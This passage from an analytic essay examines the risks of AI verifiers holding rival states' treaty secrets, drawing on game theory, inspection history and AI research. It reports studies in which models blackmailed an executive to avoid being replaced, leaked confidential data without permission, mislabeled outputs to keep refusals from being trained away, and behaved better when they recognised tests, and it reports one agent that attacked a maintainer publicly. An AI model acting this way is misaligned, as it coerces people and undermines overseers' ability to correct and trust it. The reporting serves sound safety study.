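Even if a treaty fixed the verifier's tests and the wording and dates of its reports, the parties might ask it for advice. In a crisis, each government would have a strong reason to ask the verifier what to do, because each would know that it had read the other's files. The verifier could answer, but it could not explain its advice without revealing the other side's secrets.

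### A recommendation worth a quarter of the stakes

States A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would reduce A's payoff by 0.10 and B's by 0.15. War is therefore worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to B. A will accept any share of at least 0.50, and B will accept any division that gives A no more than 0.75. The gap between these limits is the bargaining range that Fearon (1995) described in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Each government knows its own limit but not the other's.

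The verifier knows both limits. It can recommend a share of 0.51 or 0.74 for A, and if refusal means war, neither government gains by refusing. If the territory produces $40 billion a year, that difference of 0.23 moves about $9 billion a year from one state to the other. The verifier's leverage in this dispute is its discretion over the whole range, a quarter of the stakes. That leverage grows with what the two sides would lose in a war. Between nuclear powers, which could lose more in a war than the territory is worth, the range might cover the entire territory.

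A published rule that always recommends the midpoint between the two limits would remove this discretion, but it would also reveal B's limit to A. A knows its own limit is 0.50, so from a recommendation of 0.625 it could work out that B's limit is 0.75 and demand 0.74 instead. To keep B's limit secret, the verifier has to choose a point from which A cannot work out that limit, and then A cannot tell whether the choice was fair or biased.

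A has some protection, because it can reject a recommendation without going straight to war. Suppose A responds to a recommendation of 0.51 by demanding 0.65, and war follows if B refuses. A risks losing 0.01 to gain 0.14, so the demand is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that B will agree. Now suppose A always thinks it has a one in four chance of getting 0.65, and B thinks it has a one in four chance of holding A to 0.60. A will then follow only recommendations of at least 0.5375, and B only those of at most 0.7125. The verifier's discretion shrinks from 0.25 to 0.175. A biased verifier that wants both sides to follow its advice must offer each at least as much as that side expects to get by rejecting it.

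### Secret reasons and difficult reasons

Governments already take advice they cannot fully follow, for example from physicists and epidemiologists. One remedy is to check small pieces of the argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out conditions under which a person can accept a language model's claim without seeing how the model works. In its example, a conference organiser tests the claim that a schedule has no conflicts by picking requirements at random and comparing them with fixed records. If the schedule breaks 5% of its requirements, 60 random checks have only about a 5% chance of missing every error, however long the schedule is.

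This works because the organiser can look at the records. If the verifier tells A that B would fight rather than accept less than a quarter of the territory, its evidence might be one sentence in B's cabinet minutes. Any official in A's government could understand that sentence, but none of them is allowed to read it, so a simpler explanation would not help.

An AI verifier could have both problems at once. Its conclusion might depend on patterns across a million of B's computer logs that a person could not follow even with permission to read the logs. Breaking the argument into small checks would then expose more of B's records. Zhang and colleagues also give conditions under which the checks reveal nothing except that the claim is true, but their model covers only claims that are definitely true or false, so it would not cover the claim that A should settle for 0.51.

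The German sociologist Max Weber made a similar distinction in his 1918 essay on parliament and government in Germany. Officials have technical knowledge, which comes from training, and official knowledge, which consists of facts they learn only through their position. Weber thought officials' most important source of power was their ability to turn official knowledge into secrets. His remedy was to give parliament a right of inquiry, so it could get the facts without relying on the officials' goodwill. A's parliament cannot have that right over B's files. Weber's officials also used secrecy largely to escape control, whereas a verifier has to keep B's secrets because B would not otherwise have agreed to the inspection.

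### Why suspicion limits unchecked advice

The persuasion scheme described earlier, which made A retaliate too often, worked because the verifier followed a published rule. If A cannot tell whether the verifier is following the rule, the verifier's reports are cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot check. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT course notes, points out that such statements carry no information when the speaker always wants the same action. A verifier that always wanted retaliation would always raise the alarm, so A would ignore it and never retaliate.

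Advice can carry some information if the verifier's interests partly match A's. Suppose A has to decide what share of its computing power to hold in reserve in case B leaves the agreement. The right share, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the verifier knows it. A chooses a share a and loses (a − θ)². The verifier loses (a − θ − b)², so it wants A to hold b more than is best for A.

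If A believed exact figures, the verifier would add b to each of them. A would expect this and subtract b, so the verifier would add more. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the speaker in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth. In this example each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, and the greatest possible number of intervals is

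N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + 1/2 √(1 + 2/b)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With b = 0.05, the formula gives three.

| Right share for A | Verifier's message | Share A holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | "Low" | 0.07 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | "Middle" | 0.30 |
| 0.47 to 1 | "High" | 0.73 |

If the right share is 0.10, the verifier would like A to hold 0.15. The message "low" leads A to hold 0.07, and "middle" leads it to hold 0.30. The verifier therefore does better with "low", the honest message. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but "middle" would move A too far.

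*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives a formula for the value of such advice. With b = 0.05, the three messages remove about 81% of A's average squared error. With b = 0.2, only two messages remain, and they remove about 27%. When b is 0.25 or more, A learns nothing from any message.

In every case A holds half its computing in reserve on average, just as it would if it knew θ. A verifier with a known bias therefore cannot push A's average choice in its preferred direction. But A's suspicion leaves it with less information, and the loss may be greatest in a crisis. Jain and Roy study an adviser whose bias depends on public news. In their main example, a factory manager who can credibly make five distinctions after news of weak demand can make none after news of strong demand, because the manager then wants a much larger factory than headquarters does.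 A verifier built to prevent war might likewise agree with A in peaceful times and disagree when A was thinking of fighting. As in Kydd's model, A would then discount its warnings.

Even a strongly biased adviser can give some credible advice. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who only wants to make a sale has two goods, and the buyer does not know which is better. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse one, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if a verifier wanted A to sign an agreement and did not care which, A could believe its advice about which of two drafts was better for A, but not about whether either was better than no agreement.

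These limits depend on A knowing the verifier's bias. If A thinks b is 0 when it is 0.05, A will believe the verifier's exact figures and hold 0.05 too much each time. The verifier's leverage therefore comes mainly from bias that the parties underestimate.

Language models reveal more in this game than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the role of the biased adviser. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the theory allows at most 0.18 to 0.53, depending on the bias. The seven models that reliably followed the required format averaged 0.82 to 0.96. They mostly stated the true value plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

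A reader who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the truth, but any other reader would be wrong by the amount of the bias. The newer reasoning models could also be strategic when prompted. After the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allowed, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. The researchers had also told each model its bias, but a verifier might pick up a bias in training that nobody knows about.

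### Advice that experience cannot test

Economists call something a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repairs are a common example. When a garage replaces a part and the car runs again, the owner still does not know whether the old part was faulty. Advice to accept 0.51 is also a credence good, because if A takes it and there is no war, A never learns whether B would have let A have 0.74.

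Car owners can protect themselves by getting the diagnosis from a garage that will not do the repair. Similarly, the parties could have the verifier report only facts and get recommendations from somebody else. But that person's advice will be much less useful if they do not know the two sides' limits, which the verifier cannot reveal without giving away the secrets.

When advice includes a forecast, A can score it against the outcome. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A verifier that gives a chip delivery a 90% chance scores 0.01 if the chips arrive and 0.81 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its real estimate.

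A would soon have scored hundreds of the verifier's forecasts about deliveries and power cuts, but very few about wars. If the verifier forecasts 30% when the true rate is 20%, A would need about 64 such forecasts to detect the gap at two standard errors. A verifier could also forecast deliveries honestly and distort only its rare statements about B's willingness to fight.

A cannot score a warning at all if it acts on it. Suppose the verifier says that B will attack unless A withdraws its troops from a border zone. A withdraws, and B does not attack. The warning may have prevented an attack, or B may never have planned one, and A sees the same thing in both cases. The forecast was about what would happen if A stayed, so A could have tested it only by staying.

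Party A could ignore a random tenth of the verifier's advice and record what happens. This might work for advice about which shipments to inspect, where a mistake does little harm, but no government would do it with warnings of war.

### Panels, debates and spies

The parties could let a small panel of people with security clearance read the evidence and say whether the advice follows from it. Similarly, in some British national security cases, a lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it, and afterwards generally cannot discuss the case with that person. But B would be very unlikely to let citizens of A read its war plans and then return home. Panel members from neutral countries would be more acceptable to B, but A would then have to trust their word instead of the verifier's, and the members would gain some of the verifier's information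 advantage.

The panel would also have trouble following difficult reasoning. Giving each member only one step of the argument would make the work easier and protect the secrets better. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues that tried this with ordinary arguments. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

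Another possibility is a debate, in which one AI system defends the recommendation, another attacks it, and a less capable judge decides who is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on claims about unfamiliar technology. Before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 41.3% of the human judges chose the correct one of two statements. Afterwards 57.6% did, though about four in ten were still wrong. Judges who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the statements, did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A government consulting one verifier is closer to the position of these judges.

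Debate improved AI judges' accuracy less reliably. When the judges were not assigned a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of the variation. In its experiments, a strong model answered programming and logic problems, a critic commented on the answer, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. The improvement came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as testimony instead of checking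 them.

Government A could not check objections based on B's files, so it could only treat them as testimony. In earlier experiments that Elasky and colleagues review, debaters helped judges who could not see a source text by presenting evidence from it. Debaters could not present evidence from B's secrets in front of A, so the debate would have to take place inside the secure system, probably with an AI judge, and A would receive only the result. A would have to trust the judge, which might share a bias with the debaters if they came from the same developer. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues, who found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best of the four methods they tested.

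A can also compare the verifier's statements with what its own spies have found. This is A's most independent check, but it is weakest where the verifier knows far more than the spies do. The verifier may also know which statements A can check, because it has read A's files, and it could report those accurately while distorting the others.

A could prevent this by keeping some intelligence from the verifier. Suppose A secretly knows the answers to 5 of the 100 questions it asks, and the verifier distorts 10 answers. If the verifier doesn't know which answers A can check, A has about a 42% chance of seeing at least one distorted answer among the five. If the verifier does know, it can avoid distorting those five, so the chance is zero. If A did find a mismatch, it could not easily tell whether the verifier was dishonest or its own spy was mistaken.

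Finally, the states could consult two verifiers, perhaps one built in each country. Wolitzky describes how this can produce complete honesty in theory. If the advisers agree, the listener believes them. If they disagree, the listener does something that both dislike, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. But if both verifiers favored peace, they might distort their advice in the same way, so their agreement would not show that they were honest. A second system would also hold both states' secrets.

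### How far AI systems can change opinions

A verifier free to discuss its advice might be very persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue about political issues with 76,977 adults in Britain, who rated their opinions on a 100-point scale. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

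The models were most persuasive when they gave people many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

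But when the researchers limited the AI to about the length and speed of a debater's messages, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A verifier that had to keep B's files secret would therefore lose much of its persuasive power, because it could not support its advice with facts from them. It could still overwhelm A's officials with public facts, or with claims about B that they could not check. Limiting it to a sentence or two would probably remove most of this advantage, but it would then have to leave out explanations that A might need.

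The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The fading matters less in a crisis, when a government may have to decide within days. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy on their own, while a minister has advisers who can argue against the verifier. But those advisers would be at a disadvantage because they could not read B's files either.

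## Threatening to disclose a secret, and deference without a threat

A verifier that could threaten to expose a government's secrets would not need to persuade that government of anything. In the example of the training limit, it could threaten to tell B about A's missing chips unless A supports a wider mandate for the verifier.

Blackmail in this sense is a conditional threat to disclose a secret. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests language models for blackmail and tells its AI judge not to count a model that simply passes damaging information to others. That is reporting, because the model has not offered silence in return for anything.

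### When a threat to disclose is credible

Suppose A would lose 100 if B learned of the chip shortage, and the verifier threatens to tell B unless A meets a demand. Before giving in, A should ask what the verifier would gain by telling B after A refuses.

A verifier that threatens to reveal A's secret to B would usually gain little by carrying out the threat, because disclosure would end its leverage over A. A could therefore refuse its demands and expect the verifier to stay silent. Refusing is riskier if the verifier holds several of A's secrets, because it can reveal a minor one to show that it is serious. Refusing is also riskier if the verifier is making demands of many parties, since exposing A would frighten the others.

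Paying the verifier doesn't end the threat, because the verifier still knows A's secret. Suppose the verifier demands 60 and promises never to ask again. A would gain by paying if it believed the promise, but a second demand for 60 would bring the total to 120, more than the 100 A would lose by exposure. If A expects a demand every year and gives each year's payment 10% less weight than the last, it will pay at most 10 a year, because 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A verifier that cannot commit to stopping therefore can't collect a large sum at once, but it may collect a small one every year. A can end the demands by replacing the missing chips or by telling B about the shortage at a time it chooses.

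The verifier would also lose its position if it carried out the threat, because neither state would give it more data once it had told B about A's chips. The threat is credible only if the verifier expects to gain more from frightening other parties than from continued access and future payments. Continued access and payments are worth a lot when the agreement has decades to run, which favours A. They are worth almost nothing when the agreement is about to collapse or the parties have decided to replace the verifier, so the threat is most credible in a crisis, when exposure would also do the most damage.

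The verifier can avoid this drawback by threatening something it is allowed to do. If it threatens to report B's undeclared computing centre unless B grants wider access, carrying out the threat would look like ordinary diligence, and A would welcome the report. A rule requiring the verifier to report every undeclared site would remove this threat.

B could also record the demand and publish it, which might end the verifier's mandate. B would be admitting that it had something to hide, but every state that accepts such a verifier already admits that.

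### Deference to someone who has made no threat

A may give way to the verifier even if it thinks disclosure is unlikely. If exposure would cost A $500 billion, and offending the verifier would raise the chance of exposure by one percentage point, A gains by making any concession that avoids the offense and costs less than $5 billion. A can work this out without being threatened. It might vote to renew the verifier's mandate or stop asking for an outside audit, and nobody could prove coercion because the verifier had made no demand.

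J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for 48 years until his death in 1972, is the best-known example of a person who supposedly held power through other people's secrets. He kept "official and confidential" files in his office, with details of politicians' private lives. According to Time, every president was reluctant to challenge him, partly because of the files and partly because he was popular with the public. An ABC documentary (1982) said many people in Washington feared him, and The Washington Times (2017) wrote of "blackmail files" that he was willing to use even against presidents. These accounts are stronger evidence of his reputation than of what he did.

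The best evidence of what Hoover did comes from the Senate committee led by Frank Church, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975. It found that in February 1962 Hoover told the attorney general, Robert Kennedy, and a White House aide that a woman with links to gangsters had been telephoning President Kennedy's secretary. In March Hoover had a private lunch with the president. The last logged call between the White House and the woman took place a few hours later. No record exists of what the two men said at lunch, so Hoover may have threatened the president, warned him or said nothing about her.

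The committee also documented a clearer attempt at coercion. In 1964 the FBI anonymously sent Martin Luther King Jr. recordings from its hidden microphones, with a letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. He did not give in. The recordings did not come from the cabinets in Hoover's office.

A White House recording from October 1971 also gives direct evidence of deference. In it, Richard Nixon worried that Hoover, if forced out, might do wide damage and bring Nixon down too. Nixon left him in office. The full history of the files will probably never be known, because Hoover's secretary destroyed a set she described as personal. An exhibit published by the Church Committee shows that the FBI held its own inquiry in 1975 into what had happened to the files from his office.

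Hoover probably gained from politicians' uncertainty about what information he had about them. The parties to an agreement would know which records they had given the verifier, but not what it had inferred from them. A government might therefore fear exposure of a secret the verifier had never inferred.

### Models that found compromising emails

Deference depends on what the parties fear, but blackmail requires a verifier or controller willing to attempt it. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models that had access to email at fictional companies. In the main blackmail scenario, a model assigned to promote American competitiveness read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96%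 of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Many models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would share their goal, but none did when the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement. In a separate scenario, a goal conflict without any threat of replacement was enough for models to leak documents to a competitor.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The emails placed the affair beside the replacement plan, and the model had few other ways to protect its goal. The researchers acknowledged this and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. But they also reported that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 7% of those in which it said it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model resorted to blackmail only because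 it recognised an obvious test, though it doesn't prove that the model's belief caused the difference.

The objection is also weaker for a verifier than for an office assistant. A government that left an agreement would threaten the goal of a verifier trained to preserve it. The verifier's files could well contain both that government's secrets and its plans to replace the verifier.

At least one agent has tried coercion outside a simulation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to the software library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

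### Later models and tests they recognise

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has engaged in blackmail in the original evaluation. Anthropic thinks blackmail by earlier models came mainly from their initial training on text, and that later safety training, mostly on chats, failed to suppress it. Training a model on examples of refusal in very similar scenarios reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting those examples so that the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to 3%. Training on ethical advice to users, which looked much less like the test, worked equally well.

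Other developers' models also seem to have improved. In a replication, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that models mostly refused, or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. It concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

A score of zero is hard to interpret if the model detects that it is being tested. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for not publishing full results for Haiku 4.5. The model's output had often included statements that it recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a real case.

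Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports an attempt to measure the effect of this awareness. On 100 prompts that offered chances to misbehave, the model took no misaligned actions. When the researchers suppressed patterns in its internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to as much as 8–9%, depending on the pattern. Suppressing random patterns of similar strength had no such effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time without any interference, so awareness probably explains only part of the improvement. Lynch and colleagues report that suppressing awareness in the original blackmail scenario raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from 0% to about 7%.

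These experiments tested a model from 2025, and newer models may be better or worse. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

A model may also blackmail someone on another person's behalf. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Even if a verifier behaved well when its own position was at stake, that would not protect A from a maker or host that controlled the verifier.

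### Keeping several parties' secrets apart

An accidental leak could harm A as much as a deliberate one. Suppose the verifier, trying to clarify B's plans, asks whether B would keep to the limit if A had a third fewer chips. The question is enough to make B suspect the shortage.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested a similar problem in 562 simulated workplace group chats. An assistant knew private facts about one employee, such as a health condition, and had to answer a colleague's question on that employee's behalf. A useful answer drew on the employee's needs or preferences without revealing the private facts behind them.

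| | Answers that leaked private facts | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no privacy instructions | 49% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, strictest instructions | 9% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no privacy instructions | 39% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, strictest instructions | 9% | 66% |

The task was harder in group conversations. When a note told the models who should not receive the information, GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of one-to-one conversations and 27% of group conversations. The stronger models often leaked information even though they could correctly answer separate questions about who was present and what was appropriate to share.

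*MAGPIE* (2025) made secrecy harder by giving agents 200 tasks that they could not solve without the private information. Despite explicit instructions not to share it, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. A verifier that helps negotiate would face the same difficulty, because it has to use A's secrets to find a deal without revealing them to B.

Outsiders may also talk a model into leaking secrets. In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of six open-weight models to make them more trusting. The models then leaked more confidential documents when an outside party asked for them, but did not commit more blackmail. Training against blackmail might therefore do little to stop a verifier from believing a false request.

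A verifier limited to three fixed statements could not make most of these mistakes in its reports. But a large inspection would probably involve many AI agents working together, and *AgentLeak* (2026) found that checking only the final outputs of such systems misses most privacy violations, because agents also pass sensitive data to one another. The models in that study are old, but the finding matters for any plan to divide the secrets among several agents.

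### What remains if the verifier is honest

An honest verifier would not blackmail anyone for its own purposes. It could still leak a secret by accident, such as by asking a careless question, but this gives it no leverage because A can't reduce the risk by making concessions to it. If A fears such a leak, A will probably withhold data.

Deference depends on what A believes about the verifier. If A wrongly suspects that an honest verifier would expose its secret, A will make the same concessions it would make to a dishonest one. The verifier cannot remove the suspicion by promising silence, because a blackmailer would make the same promise. A strict reporting rule would help more, since A would have less reason to think that pleasing the verifier affects what B learns.

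A well-meaning verifier might break the rule if it thought disclosure was right. Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result, where managers told the models to drop their objections. In 9 of 260 runs across 13 models, the model sent confidential information outside the company without permission. No model did so in more than 3 of its 20 runs. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4.5 found its outside channels blocked, so it gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced such failures, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

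Moral objections also affected models' verdicts. In another experiment, Claude models labeled whether an AI system had obeyed its operator in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time when told that a "non-compliant" label would be used to train such refusals away, and 3% of the time when told that a "compliant" label would have that effect.

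If governments knew that a verifier might act on its moral views, they would have a reason to avoid offending it. A might drop a lawful military project that the verifier seemed to disapprove of, even though the verifier had never mentioned A's secrets.

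## What past inspectors and go-betweens did with states' secrets

Two international inspectorates have held rival states' confidential records for decades without gaining any visible power over those states, which suggests that holding secrets is not enough to bring leverage. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, inspects chemical plants and oversaw the destruction of its members' declared stockpiles.

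### Inspectorates that never dominated their members

States have mostly had more power over inspectors than inspectors have had over states. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. American and British forces invaded less than two weeks later. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had listened to ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats while looking for grounds to replace him.

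The IAEA and the OPCW both work under strict confidentiality rules. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement forbids the agency to pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except for what its Board and certain staff need to do their jobs. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can require inspectors to read the drawings on site rather than send the drawings to Vienna. The state can also reject individual inspectors. The OPCW classifies data at three levels, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A standing commission settles disputes over breaches.

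The rules have not prevented leaks. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran usually reach journalists within hours of going to member states. Internal OPCW documents that leaked in 2019 disputed the agency's findings on a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, and an OPCW investigation blamed two former inspectors for breaches of confidentiality. These leaks added to public argument, but neither agency is known to have used a secret to extract a concession. A successful threat would be hard to detect, though, since neither side would want to publicise it.

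### What the agencies could not see

These agencies are a weak test of what an AI verifier could do, because they know much less than it would. The IAEA counts nuclear material and does not read war plans. It has a few hundred inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The five recognised nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their own choosing to the IAEA, so it has no inventory of their warheads. The OPCW saw the American and Russian chemical stockpiles, but both governments had already agreed to destroy them, and the secrets lost their military value as the weapons disappeared.

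States also limit what inspectors see during a visit. In 2004 Brazil put screens around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant and let the IAEA check only what went in and came out.

The closest precedent for a verifier that serves two rivals also involves Brazil. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The agency holds both countries' records and has never become a power in its own right. But the two countries had largely reconciled before they created it, and its inspectors come from their own nuclear establishments.

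*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), a short study from a research sprint, classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 two-party mechanisms, the parties inspected each other directly. Outside bodies appeared mostly in agreements with many members, where they carried out nearly half of the inspections. They also handled 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a check because it suspects another of cheating. Governments seem to want an institution involved when the accusation is serious, but two great rivals have almost never handed their secrets to one.

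Even a weak inspectorate has some discretion. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that specialists spent a decade changing the design of the IAEA's inspection system without explaining the changes to member states. The new approach judged each country as a whole, using many kinds of information, instead of applying the same checklist to every plant. Russia and other members objected that this could let political judgements decide who received more scrutiny, and the agency had to write long reports defending it. The dispute was about how inspectors chose what to look at, and a verifier bound by a fixed reporting rule could still steer its results through that choice. The members noticed within a few years and had the votes and the money to push back.

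### Intelligence on loan from member states

Governments often tell the IAEA where to look for violations. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) explains why a government would do this instead of announcing a violation itself. Suppose A's satellites photograph a secret plant in B. If A publishes the pictures, B learns how good the satellites are and hides the next plant better. If A gives them to the agency in confidence, inspectors can ask to visit the site without revealing A's methods. To be useful, the agency therefore has to be good at keeping secrets from its own members.

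Carnegie and Carson find that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. They studied every known case of nuclear proliferation, but there are few, so other changes over the same period could explain part of the fall. They also find that states supplying intelligence gain subtle leverage as a side effect. A supplier can choose which violations the agency hears about. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that governments enforcing the nuclear rules publicise violations selectively, partly because exposing too many would make cheating look normal.

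A government that supplies intelligence to inspectors can choose when to share it. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, but the United States did not give the IAEA its evidence that the building was a nuclear reactor until April 2008, when there was little left to inspect. In Iran's case, governments gave the agency documents about suspected weapons research but did not allow it to give Iran copies of many of them. Iran had to answer evidence it could not fully examine, and it called the documents forgeries.

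Inspectors can check the intelligence that states give them. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA papers that supposedly recorded an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger, and the agency soon established that they were fakes. Acton (2014) concludes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence services and inspectors but is critical to effective verification.

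An AI verifier would still need tips from states to find a computing centre that appears in no record. A state with good spies could then report its rival's violations and say nothing about those of its friends.

### American eavesdropping through UNSCOM

On 6 January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe, citing sources in Kofi Annan's office, reported that the United States had used UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, to gather its own intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to the reports, this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for the air strikes of December 1998.

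The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story. It said it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, that intercepted the security services' coded radio messages, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. American officials passed the parts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. They blamed Iraq for the overlap between intelligence on its weapons programmes and intelligence on its regime, because the same institutions guarded both.

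In Blackwell's terms, UNSCOM received a garbling of what Washington had, meaning a version with detail removed or noise added. The commission took the political risk of the operation but knew less than the United States, one of the governments it reported to.

A second operation became public in March. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The Washington Post reported that they had hidden antennas in it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that this operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and took place without its knowledge. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, all denied knowing about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged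 that the United States had gathered intelligence and said everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether the commission had been told.

Inspections had already stopped before the revelations. Iraq had blocked them in August 1998, and the last inspectors had left just before the December strikes. But the revelations made inspections harder to restart. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and Butler announced that he would not seek another term. A UN panel recommended even more intrusive monitoring but wanted UN employees to do it where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, and inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

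Coe and Vaynman think fear of this kind of spying explains Iraq's behaviour throughout the 1990s. The CIA was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and it reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. To confirm that Iraq had disarmed, inspectors needed access to the presidential palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him from assassination. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

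By 1996 Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This claim goes beyond their evidence about the inspections, because it depends on proof of disarmament satisfying an American government that also wanted Saddam gone.

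Washington gained less from its advantage than it might have hoped. It learned a good deal about the regime's security, but the coup plots failed, and Iraq responded to the danger by giving inspectors less access.

### The secret owners of Crypto AG

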